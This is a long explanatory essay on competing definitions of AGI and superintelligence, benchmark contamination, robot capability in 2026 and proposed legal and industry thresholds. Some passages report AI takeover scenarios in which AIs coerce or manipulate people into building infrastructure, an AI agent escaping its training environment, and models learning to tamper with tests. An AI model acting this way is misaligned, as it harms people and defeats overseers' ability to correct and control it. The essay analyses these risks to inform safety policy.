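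The comparison group can matter as much as the tasks. Most adults in the world know no Finnish, so an AI with a vocabulary of a hundred Finnish words would translate it better than the median adult, but worse than anyone who translates Finnish for a living. Morris and colleagues compare AI with skilled adults, which avoids this problem but requires deciding who counts as skilled. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults who have completed at least upper secondary education, and would give them the same instructions and tools as the AI.

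Even a modest standard is hard to meet if the AI must match people at everything. Suppose an AI must beat the median person in all ten of Burnell and colleagues' faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would meet this standard. Human abilities tend to go together, so the real share would be larger, but most people would still fail. An AI that is at least average at everything would therefore be more versatile than most people, even without counting its speed.

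### Tests that leak into training

A model may do well on a test because its training data included the answers. Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions, 100 of which have leaked, and a model could solve half of the questions without having seen the answers. It will get the 100 leaked questions right and half of the other 400, for a score of 60% instead of 50%. If the pass mark were 55%, the model would pass only because of the leak.

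Burnell and colleagues recommend keeping test questions private and having an independent organization check the results. They also note that many good benchmarks are fully public. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest rephrasing questions or asking similar but distinct ones, since a model that has only memorized an answer will often fail when the details change.

Keeping a test's questions secret doesn't stop a company from training a model on thousands of similar problems. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarizes François Chollet's argument that a developer with enough training data can make a system skilled at a benchmark without making it reason well about anything else. This matters more for definitions by breadth than for definitions by speed. An AI that has practised protein design until it outperforms every laboratory can design proteins quickly. But once an AI has practised the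 sample tasks on a breadth test, its score no longer shows how well it would do at everything the test left out.

### How uneven AI was in late 2026

GPT-5's profile is out of date, but later models are still uneven. Three sets of results from November 2026 show this in different ways.

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Fable's score is about 16 times the best score from 13 months earlier, but it still fell short of the professional on nearly three projects in five.

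In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues at Google (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, which they built from questions that some model had already got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when a question counted as correct only if they got it right every time, across repeated attempts and slightly different versions. Visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text.

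Kelly and colleagues started from known failures, so models probably do better on easy questions in general. But small failure rates add up in long jobs. An AI that gets each step right 97% of the time has only a 54% chance of finishing a 20-step job without an error, assuming that the errors are independent.

The Epoch AI test described at the start of this section was graded by hand. Against the standard for employees, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 82%. Epoch's index of benchmark scores does not reflect this 17-point difference, since the two models roughly tie on it. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data center.

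One organization's tasks are a small sample, and Epoch's standard may be higher than most employers'. Still, this kind of test is hard to pass by practising on benchmarks, and it reveals weaknesses in judgment that exams and time horizons would not show.

### Breadth and speed can come apart

A system can be broad without being faster than a group. An AI might score 100% on Hendrycks and colleagues' test, work at the pace of an educated adult and need so much computing power that its developer could run only one copy. On a job that takes one person 1,000 hours and can be divided completely among workers, ten people would finish in 100 hours and the AI would take 1,000. Its speed factor would be 0.1, even though it was an AGI. Cheaper computing would eventually let the developer run thousands of copies, but the AI would be no broader than before.

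A system can also be much faster than a group of humans but extremely narrow. For example, a hypothetical theorem prover that accepts only formal statements might solve in a day what would take every mathematics department in the world a year. It would get at most 10 points for mathematics, plus perhaps 2 for deduction and 1 for quick arithmetic. GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27. By this measure, the prover would be less than half as close to AGI as GPT-4, but it would meet any speed-based definition that covered only proofs.

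For this reason, evidence that an AI meets a definition based on breadth doesn't show that it meets one based on speed, or vice versa. A company could announce AGI without showing that its AI can work faster than a laboratory, and a famous proof by an AI wouldn't show that it could run an office.

### The case that AGI is not a milestone

Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody should wait for AGI, however carefully people define it. After OpenAI released its o3 model in 2025, they argued that a company's announcement of AGI would give businesses and governments no reason to act differently.

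They compare AGI with the atomic bomb, which was a real milestone because the explosion proved that the bomb worked and its use immediately affected the war. They expect neither to be true of AGI. No particular level of ability stands out as the threshold, and AI affects the economy only after companies reorganize, workers retrain and laws change. Those changes took decades with electricity and computing.

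Narayanan and Kapoor also object to each way of defining AGI. Definitions based on how a system works inside are hard to check, and those based on benchmarks encourage companies to train for the benchmarks. OpenAI's definition, based on economic impact, would at least pick out something important, but they argue that it describes the world instead of an AI. For example, whether AI outperforms medical researchers depends partly on whether we let it run large experiments on people. They think we shouldn't, so AI couldn't fully do a medical researcher's job, no matter how able it is. They conclude that people could recognize AGI defined this way only in retrospect.

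Events in 2026 partly support them, since OpenAI's announcement of the AGI era had no effect on its agreement with Microsoft. But the companies' earlier agreement did attach consequences to AGI, so even an arbitrary threshold can matter a lot once it is in a contract.

Burnell and colleagues, by contrast, call AGI a "critical milestone". They argue that a system with all of humanity's cognitive abilities would be a historic and philosophical event, and that better measurement would help governments prepare for it. This doesn't really answer Narayanan and Kapoor, because an event can be philosophically important without changing the economy that year. Genewein and colleagues are closer to the sceptics on this point. They suggest a series of large changes across science and technology may be more likely than one sudden change when AGI arrives.

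The argument from slow adoption is much weaker for deliberate harm. A hospital can't use AI well until it has retrained its staff, but a small group trying to make a pathogen doesn't have to wait for the rest of the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that ability isn't the same as power, and that people can refuse to let AI act without supervision. That gives companies and regulators good reason to insist on oversight, but it does little to stop someone who wants to cause harm.

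Even so, this objection supports thresholds for particular dangers more than a threshold for AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues define "pandemic AI" and "cyberwarfare AI" separately, and note that some strategically important kinds of AI could arrive before AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor want early warning of AI that rapidly improves AI, which they say definitions of AGI don't capture. METR gave this kind of warning when it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and it didn't have to decide whether Claude was an AGI to make that estimate.

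### The values inside the definitions

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, accept that people will keep trying to define AGI, but argue that choices in defining it that look technical depend on views about what is worth doing. They compare intelligence with health. Calling something intelligent or healthy both describes it and expresses approval, so people with different values will draw the boundaries differently.

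OpenAI's values are fairly plain from its definition, which counts only paid work. The value judgments in other definitions are easier to miss. Morris and colleagues exclude physical tasks without explaining why, although those are no harder to test. One well-known test, for example, would have a machine enter an unfamiliar home and make coffee. The researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig claimed in 2023 that language models had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. They acknowledged that the models were bad at arithmetic and at sticking to facts, but didn't explain why those abilities were less important.

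Another such choice is whether to compare AI with one person or a group, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think it's unclear which would be the better goal. Their criticism also applies to definitions based on speed, which leave out work whose value lies partly in the time people spend on it. Finishing sooner is clearly better when developing a vaccine, but not when bringing up a child or keeping a lonely person company.

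Legg and Hutter tried to avoid such judgments by basing their definition on computation instead of any human culture, but they still had to decide that simple environments count more than complex ones. They also treat intelligence as the ability to achieve whatever goals an agent has, which leaves out the ability to judge whether a goal is worth pursuing. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest that this judgment could also be part of intelligence.

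They mainly want authors to be open about value judgments, which they don't regard as a flaw. Some later definitions are more open about theirs. Hendrycks and colleagues say they leave out physical skills because they want to measure the mind and not the machinery attached to it, and they admit that other weights would be reasonable. Burnell and colleagues report a profile with no overall score, so a reader who cares most about social cognition can look at that first. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), a follow-up by Blili-Hamelin and others, goes further and argues that the field should stop organizing itself around AGI.

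Openness answers only part of their criticism, because they also want the people whom AI will affect to help choose its goals. Experts wrote all four definitions. A nurse who thinks comforting a frightened patient takes more intelligence than calculus can now look up how many points each is worth, but she had no say in setting them.

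## How definitions by independence from people differ

An AI could get full marks in all ten of Hendrycks and colleagues' domains and still shut down within weeks if nobody maintained its power supply. Independence-based definitions depend on whether the AI could keep itself running without people. They differ in how much equipment the AI may start with and how long it must keep running.

### Buterin's two definitions

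Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, defines AGI as AI powerful enough to continue civilization by itself if it was running in a robot body and all humans suddenly disappeared, according to the cryptocurrency news site Coinlive. He sees this as the point where AI changes from "a tool that constantly relies on human input" into a self-sufficient form of life. He admits that the definition is very difficult to measure.

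Buterin defines ASI as AI that produces work to which people working alongside it can no longer add anything. This definition doesn't involve survival. His example is chess, where he says this happened only in the past decade. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the best human player, in 1997, so people remained useful as a computer's partner for roughly two decades after that.

An AI could meet the second definition without meeting the first if "productivity" covers only mental work. For example, an AI that can't control a robot hand, but whose designs no engineer can improve, would be an ASI but not an AGI. If "productivity" also covers physical work, this AI is neither, because the people who build what it designs still add value.

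The "human obsolescence" test that Genewein and colleagues considered and rejected is close to Buterin's definition of ASI, since it compares an AI working alone with the same AI helped by a large group of people. Testers could run it, unlike a test of survival. If an AI solved 70 of 100 research problems alone and 71 with the help of fifty experts, the testers would only have to decide whether a difference of one counts as "virtually identical". The list of problems has to be broad, because a pocket calculator would pass a test that only covered multiplication, where a mathematician's help adds nothing.

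AI in late 2026 would probably fail this test. Levent Alpöge's guidance seems to have mattered to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and people at Google DeepMind were still involved in most code changes. But even an AI that passed might depend on people for electricity, because the test measures only the quality of its work. Genewein and colleagues leave progress in general robotics out of their report.

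### Cotra's self-sufficient AI

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, now a researcher at METR, developed the idea of survival in much more detail by proposing a milestone she calls a self-sufficient AI population. The population includes AI systems and the chips, power stations, factories and robots that support them. It is self-sufficient if the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely, meaning until they approach hard physical limits, even if "every human being suddenly dropped dead".

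Just to keep running, the AIs would have to maintain their power supply, chips and buildings, probably by operating swarms of robots. To grow, they could at first make their software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. Once they ran out of such improvements, they would need more hardware, so they would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centers and power stations.

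Over longer periods, the AIs would also have to find substitutes for materials that ran out, cope with pollution from their own factories, and protect themselves against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra expects this to require science far beyond what people know today. She ignores the possibility that the AIs would also make themselves more intelligent, because she wants a minimal threshold.

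The AIs wouldn't have to do everything people do, because a lot of human work is useful only to people. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, distinguishes a "machine economy" from a "human economy". The machine economy contains the industries that create and maintain machines: mining, materials, real estate, construction, utilities, manufacturing and freight. The human economy includes health care, farming, education and entertainment. An AI population could survive even if none of the AIs were competent at nursing or teaching, so it could be self-sufficient and still fail a definition based on breadth.

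Critch's story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* also describes how companies might build a machine economy without anyone planning to. Competition pushes companies to automate their management and engineering, and they replace nearly all their workers. Highly automated companies in materials, construction and utilities trade with one another and with robotic manufacturers, until together they can operate without any other company. Eventually they use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need and machines don't. No single AI in the story is self-sufficient, so testing one model at a time would not reveal that the group is. Cotra's definition would include this case because it covers the whole AI population and its infrastructure.

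A definition of independence has to specify which resources the AI can rely on, because even a self-sufficient population needs some to start with. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) points out that people often misunderstand self-replication as building oneself entirely from scratch. Even people don't meet that standard, since they rely on plants for food and oxygen. For example, a data center with a 20-year supply of spare chips might run for 20 years without making any. It would meet a definition that required ten years of operation, but not Cotra's.

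### Being independent and being able to become so

Whether an AI population is self-sufficient depends on deployment as well as ability. Suppose an AI could operate every machine in a power station, but people still do the repairs. If everyone died, the remaining equipment might keep the electricity on for three months, but the AI would need 18 months to build enough robots to take over the repairs. That AI wouldn't be self-sufficient under Cotra's definition. It could still be an AGI under Buterin's, because his thought experiment gives the AI a body, though he doesn't specify how many robots it would have.

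Cotra thinks it is an advantage that her milestone depends on deployment. She expects companies to automate the production of AI as soon as they can, because this would make it faster and cheaper. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years. Her argument is convincing for research inside AI companies, which are already automating it aggressively, but less so for mines and electricity grids, where equipment lasts for decades and AI companies don't make the decisions. Cotra replies that AI companies could take over other parts of the supply chain themselves.

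*The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024) notes that people might also deliberately delay AI's independence, because they have bargaining power over it while it depends on them. A government could do this by requiring human staff at every power station. The AI would then fail Cotra's definition, even though its abilities were unchanged.

A system can also become independent in stages. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) describes a hypothetical machine industry on Mars that starts out relying on Earth and gradually takes over its own high-precision supply chains. The paper suggests this could take from several decades to a century. The industry would be capable of becoming independent long before it did, so a drafter has to decide whether the definition covers systems that could become independent or only those that already are. If it covers the former, the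 drafter also has to specify how quickly they could do so and with whose help.

### The connection with extinction

Cotra chose this milestone because she studies whether AI could take over the world. AIs that killed everyone before they could maintain themselves would soon shut down. An AI population that meant to outlive humanity would therefore have to become self-sufficient first, perhaps by manipulating or coercing people into building what it needed.

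Self-sufficiency is a late warning sign. Cotra accepts that AI could take control of the world while still relying on people for important physical work, and says we shouldn't wait for self-sufficiency before putting safeguards in place. Her argument applies only to AI that plans to survive. A group of people who used AI to design a deadly pathogen, or an AI that didn't care about being shut down, could cause extinction without the infrastructure AI would need to sustain itself.

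### Ten years or fifty

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population could exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. The journalist Timothy B. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, with a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens. Cotra and Lee discuss why they disagree in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*

Cotra thinks millions of robots could be enough for an AI civilization of reasonable size, while Lee has in mind 100 million to a billion. This difference explains only a few years of the gap. If factories made 10,000 good humanoid robots this year and doubled production every year, they would have made about 10 million after ten years, 100 million after just over 13 and a billion after 17.

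A bigger question is when the doubling starts. Cotra thinks today's humanoid robots are limited mainly by their AI, so better AI could make existing designs useful. Lee thinks their bodies are also far from good enough, because their hands lack a human hand's sense of touch and the robots break down too often. Durability matters a lot at this scale. Ten million robots that each ran for a week between repairs would need 520 million repairs a year, but only a million if they ran for ten years.

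Lee also worries about knowledge that nobody has written down. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left behind the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra answers that companies have a strong incentive to train AI on these skills, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could work out the rest by trial and error. Under her definition, though, the AI would have to do so before too many of its existing chips failed.

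Robots may not be the only way for AI to become independent of people. Cotra thinks superintelligent AI might direct laboratory work that produces tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out, but thinks it could take decades.

The history of robot forecasts supports Lee's view. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) quote a Wall Street analyst who said in 1983 that the real market for personal robots was ten years away, and a South Korean minister who predicted in 2005 that every household in the country would have a robot by 2020. Even so, Bhamidipaty and colleagues think the evidence that general-purpose robots are coming is now much stronger.

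### What could stand in for a test

Nobody can test whether AI is independent of people by removing everyone from the world. A company could keep people out of one data center and its power station for a year, which would show whether robots can maintain them. But if replacement chips arrived from outside, the trial wouldn't show whether AI could make them. dnhkng writes in *The Silicon Leash* that every advanced chip depends on lithography machines made only by the Dutch company ASML, which relies on more than 5,000 suppliers. A complete trial would therefore have to include a large part of the world economy.

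One substitute is to count the people AI still needs. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people currently sustain the AI population, and she wants researchers to map the whole production process and track how this number changes. The number matters for safety well before it reaches zero, because if AI needed only a few thousand people, it might find enough by coercing some and persuading others.

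Lee doubts that the number could fall that far, because the remaining jobs would be scattered across the world. If a robot at a mine in Chile can do 99% of the work, someone still has to be in Chile for the rest. The skills these people need also matter. Cotra imagines an AI directing unskilled workers through cameras and earpieces. A thousand such workers would be much easier to find than a thousand experienced chip engineers. A count should therefore show where the people are and what they need to know.

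Another substitute is the share of the chip and power supply chain that companies have automated, but this average can be very misleading. If the chain involves 1,000 kinds of job and machines do 990 of them, it is 99% automated, but chip production would still stop without people if one of the other ten jobs is repairing the lithography machines. Lee expects roughly this outcome, with specialized robots doing 95% to 99% of a job and people doing the rest. A more informative measure would be an estimate of the shortest time any essential job could go undone before production stopped.

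Yamakawa's list of 21 technologies could serve as a checklist. It includes self-repair, spare parts and energy supply, and he considers each with full human support, remote support or none. He concludes that complete self-sufficiency could take more than a century at the technology level of 2024. But he compiled the list with ChatGPT's help and had language models rate each item's difficulty, so the ratings are very weak evidence about when any of this will happen.

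### How capable robots were in 2026

Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, reviewed what robots could do without human control in February. Robots were delivering food, moving goods around warehouses and picking up varied items with more than 99% reliability. They were much worse at assembly. No robot had connected all the cables inside a computer case, and none had come close to putting together IKEA furniture by itself.

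Robots were also typically three to ten times slower than people. Working 20 hours a day partly makes up for this. In that time, a robot three times slower than a person does 6.7 hours of human work, and one ten times slower does 2 hours. For independence, even a very slow robot may be fast enough, because robots only have to repair machines as fast as they break. If 10,000 machines break each month and robots can repair 12,000, the system keeps going, even if people could have repaired 60,000, which would make the robots' speed factor only 0.2.

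Rivière and Denain think the main problem is that robots rarely show they can handle new objects and places without more training. This would be a serious weakness in machines that had to deal with any problem without human help.

Progress since then has been fast. On November 10, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5, a model that controls robots directly from images and instructions. *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), a Chinese technology report by 智东西, compares it with the previous model. The success rate rose from 0% to 93% for closing a toolbox, from 29% to 75% for taking down a hanging mug, and from 0% to 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan.

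Humanoid robots running Google's models also sorted metal brackets on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, with a success rate of 96%. But 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that this was a proof of concept, and that Google didn't disclose how many trials it ran, how long they lasted or how fast the lines moved.

The remaining 4% matters a lot for independence. If a person needs as long to fix each failure as a robot spends on each attempt, one person could look after 25 robots, and 10 million robots would need 400,000 people on duty at any time. At 99.9% reliability, they would need 10,000.

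Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested whether general-purpose language models could control a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised every task five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and was then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. This is some evidence of the adaptability that Rivière and Denain found lacking, though only in simulation.

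Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they have to drive a robot's joints themselves, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a controller trained for that robot.

Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracked five benchmarks and measured the share of tasks on which the best system succeeds at least 80% of the time. That share rose from 17% to 25% in a year, then to 43% in the next three months. Language models now hold the top two places in Playground's ranking, ahead of systems designed for robots. But robots are still slow, and most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

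These results mostly support Cotra's view that better brains can make existing bodies far more useful. So does *Scientific American*'s interview *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*. The designer of a set of robot challenges had expected turning a key to require a sense of force, but a robot did it with cameras alone. But Rivière and Denain report that the robot was about five times slower than a person and hadn't been shown to open other locks. None of these tests addresses Lee's concern about durability, because simulated robots don't wear out and short demonstrations don't show how often real ones need repairs.

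### Four systems under three definitions

The table shows whether four imagined systems meet one version of each kind of definition. The speed definition requires a system to finish computer-based research and engineering ten times as fast as 10,000 experts. The breadth definition requires it to match a well-educated adult in all ten of Hendrycks and colleagues' domains. The independence definition requires it to be able to keep running and replace its own parts for 50 years without people, using only equipment that already exists when they leave.

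| Imagined system | Speed | Breadth | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A research system that designs chips and software faster than any company, but can't form lasting memories | Yes | No | No |
| A digital office worker that matches an educated adult at all mental work, at the same pace and with only one copy | No | Yes | No |
| A robot settlement that slowly mines materials and rebuilds itself by fixed methods | No | No | Yes |
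| An AI that outperforms any organization at all mental work, while people run its power stations and chip factories by law | Yes | Yes | No |

The research system can produce in a month what would take 10,000 engineers most of a year. But it starts every project with no memory of the last one, so it scores zero in one of the ten domains, however well it does in the others. It also fails definitions based on independence, because people have to manufacture the chips it designs.

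The developer of the AI office worker could truthfully claim to have built AGI under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, but one copy running at a human pace can't work faster than 10,000 experts. Even if the developer could afford enough copies to meet the speed definition, the copies would still depend on people to keep the power on, so they would not meet a definition based on independence.

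The robot settlement might not be able to hold a conversation or solve an equation. It still meets the independence criterion, as bacteria would, because surviving and reproducing don't require broad intelligence if the environment stays suitable. It would probably fail Cotra's own definition, which requires growth to continue indefinitely, because a settlement with fixed methods couldn't invent a substitute when an essential mineral ran out.

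Only the law prevents the last system from being independent. If it could also control robots well enough, it might already meet Buterin's definition of AGI. If the government repealed the law and companies replaced their workers with robots, the system could become independent without any change to the AI. Until then, a regulator who relied only on Cotra's definition would treat it the same as the digital office worker.

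## Turn the definition into a threshold that a law or a company can apply

The definition that suits a law depends on which harm the law is meant to prevent.

| Threshold based on | Danger it tracks best | Example it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Speed against a group | AI produces work faster than people can check it or defend against it | A slow system that teaches one person to make a pathogen |
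| Speed of AI research | New models arrive before anyone has learned to control the last ones | Misuse of a model that already exists |
| Breadth | People lose their jobs, and the bargaining power that comes with them | A program that is good only at hacking |
| Independence | AI could outlive humanity | An AI that seizes power while people still run its power stations |
| One dangerous ability | One kind of attack | Every other kind |

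The main reason to include speed in a legal threshold is that a faster AI needs more people to check its work. When Claude rewrote Bun, it produced over a million lines of code in 11 days. A reviewer who reads 400 lines an hour would need 2,500 hours to read a million lines, so about 28 reviewers working eight hours a day could have kept up. If an AI wrote the same amount in one day, keeping up would take more than 300 reviewers.

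In general, if checking a piece of work takes a fraction c of the time people would need to do it,

reviewers needed = c × speed factor × size of the human group

Suppose an AI is ten times as fast as a group of 100 people, and checking the work takes people a tenth as long as doing it. Keeping up then takes 100 reviewers. If the AI is 30 times as fast, it takes 300, and a company with only 100 would leave two thirds of the work unchecked. Speed is much less dangerous where computers can do the checking.

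### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence on September 3, 2026. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) covered its introduction on September 23. The bill, which has not become law, would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set safety rules.

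*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, counts a system as ASI if it meets either of two definitions. The first covers AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers AI that could "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

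The first definition sets a low bar. An AI that only matches people would usually count as AGI, and the summary doesn't specify whether "human" means a typical adult or an expert. GPT-5 scored at least nine out of ten in three of Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains in 2025, so a court might have to decide whether three domains are a "broad range". The second definition sets a very high bar, and nobody can safely test whether a system meets it. It would matter mainly for a narrow system, such as one that could disable a government through hacking alone.

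The bill also bans systems that have any one of six "precursor" traits, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). One trait, the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, is the closest the bill comes to a speed-based definition, but the bill doesn't specify how large the speedup must be or what date to measure it from. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which might or might not count as "greatly" accelerating.

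"Automate" is even less clear. If it means automating any part of AI research, the bill covers software that engineers have used for years to choose a model's settings. If it means automating the whole process, the bill may not cover any existing system. Reason favours a broad reading and points out that the sponsors said current models "can automate research to build smarter AI". This is a strong objection to the drafting, because the penalties include up to 20 years in prison and apply to reckless as well as deliberate violations.

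Casar has since suggested a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement. The current bill uses that phrase only once and doesn't define it, so the narrower bill would need a new definition.

### A draft agreement that counts computing operations

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, drafted a treaty for the same purpose. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Like the Act's second definition, the treaty mainly targets AI that could permanently disempower humanity, which the researchers think would plausibly lead to extinction.

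But inspectors would not have to judge whether any system could do this. They would count the arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model, known as FLOP:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations as the upper limit allows. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low because nobody knows how much training would make a model dangerous.

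The treaty would also ban groups of more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip does 500 trillion useful operations a second, 16 of them would reach 10²² operations in about two weeks and 10²⁴ in about four years. A small secret project could therefore exceed the 10²² limit quite easily, but not the 10²⁴ limit.

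The big advantage of this approach over the Act's is that inspectors can count operations while a model is still in training, but can measure its abilities only after it has developed them. The drawback is that the same number of operations produces more capable models each year, as algorithms and data improve. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict some AI research too, but those restrictions would be much harder to verify than a limit on chips.

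Models can also become more useful by reasoning for longer after training. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that many governments were basing their rules on the scale of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, just as companies were turning to reasoning instead. He cited evidence that progress from pretraining might be stalling. That progress has since sped up again, but his warning about the rules still holds because companies now improve their models through both pretraining and reasoning.

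### OpenAI's proposal to limit how far AI exceeds people

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) explains that a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and as people became more capable. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

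Altman and Brockman want shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind. They say OpenAI paused work on its most capable models in September, after an AI agent escaped from its training environment, and that the pause was costly. But they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to those that don't.

They suggest perplexity as a measure of progress. OpenAI's chief scientist had made the case for it a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict an enormous amount of text, and that other techniques mostly put that intelligence to use. Being able to multiply, for example, helps a model predict what follows "17 × 24 =".

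Perplexity measures how much probability a model gives to the words, or pieces of words, that actually come next:

loss = average of −ln(probability of the correct next word)

perplexity = e^loss

If a model always gives the correct word a probability of 25%, its perplexity is 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely words. At 50%, its perplexity is 2. A computer could then store the text in half the space, which is why Pachocki treats prediction and compression as equivalent.

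Perplexity doesn't reach a ceiling as soon as most benchmarks do, and a company can measure it before the later stages of training. It also reflects some important changes. OpenAI tested 13 models on code from its own codebase that they hadn't seen in training, and published the results. From these results, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

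### Kaplan's examples of equal loss and unequal ability

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but he thinks it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The first is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Models learn much of what they know about solving scientific problems and writing code during this stage.

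oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, lists examples that compare loss with a capability index. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the index. The differences between OpenAI's models are larger.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
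| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A rule banning models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 were almost three years apart but differed little in pretraining. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 in 2023 might therefore have had almost no effect until 2026.

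Kaplan's second objection is that a company can change its loss by adjusting how it trains or tests a model. Companies also test on their own private code, so outsiders can compare how fast each company's loss is falling but not the losses themselves. The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. For example, a model rewarded when its code passes a test may learn to tamper with the test. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, warns that companies could use the delay to find better ways to train models.

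These objections are convincing against a limit based on loss alone, but weaker against Pachocki's full proposal, which would combine loss with other measurements. Anthropic would also combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The two companies mainly disagree about how much weight to give perplexity.

### How fast AI could improve at a fixed perplexity

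In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much a limit on perplexity would slow progress. He used 19 reasoning models that anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. He predicted each finished model's score on Epoch AI's capability index from its release date and its perplexity before the later stages of training.

Models with the same perplexity improved by 6.9 points a year, while the best downloadable models improved by 13.3 points a year. A limit on perplexity would therefore slow improvement to 52% of the usual pace (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). In two years under such a limit, models would gain about 14 points, roughly what they would otherwise gain in one year.

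Ivanov got a similar result whether he measured perplexity on code, web pages or other text, which is some reassurance about OpenAI's choice to measure it on code. But he isn't sure that the result applies to the leading companies' private models. His data also come from a period when developers were free to improve both stages of training. Under a limit, they would put more effort into the later stages, so progress could be faster than he estimates. He therefore concludes that a limit would "at most halve" the speed of progress.

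Ivanov also gives an extreme example of how to cheat a rule that bans models with low perplexity. A model that never writes the letter Z gives zero probability to any word containing one, so its perplexity is infinite on any test that includes such a word. It would pass the rule even if it were extremely capable. A regulator would notice this trick but might miss a subtler one.

### How to connect these measures to speed

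None of these rules measures how long an AI takes to do what a group of people can do.

| Rule | What someone has to measure | Group of people in the comparison | Does faster work count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Act's main definition | Ability across a broad range of tasks | Not stated | No |
| The Act's AI research trait | Effect on AI research | Not stated | Yes, but with no number |
| The draft agreement | Training operations | None | No |
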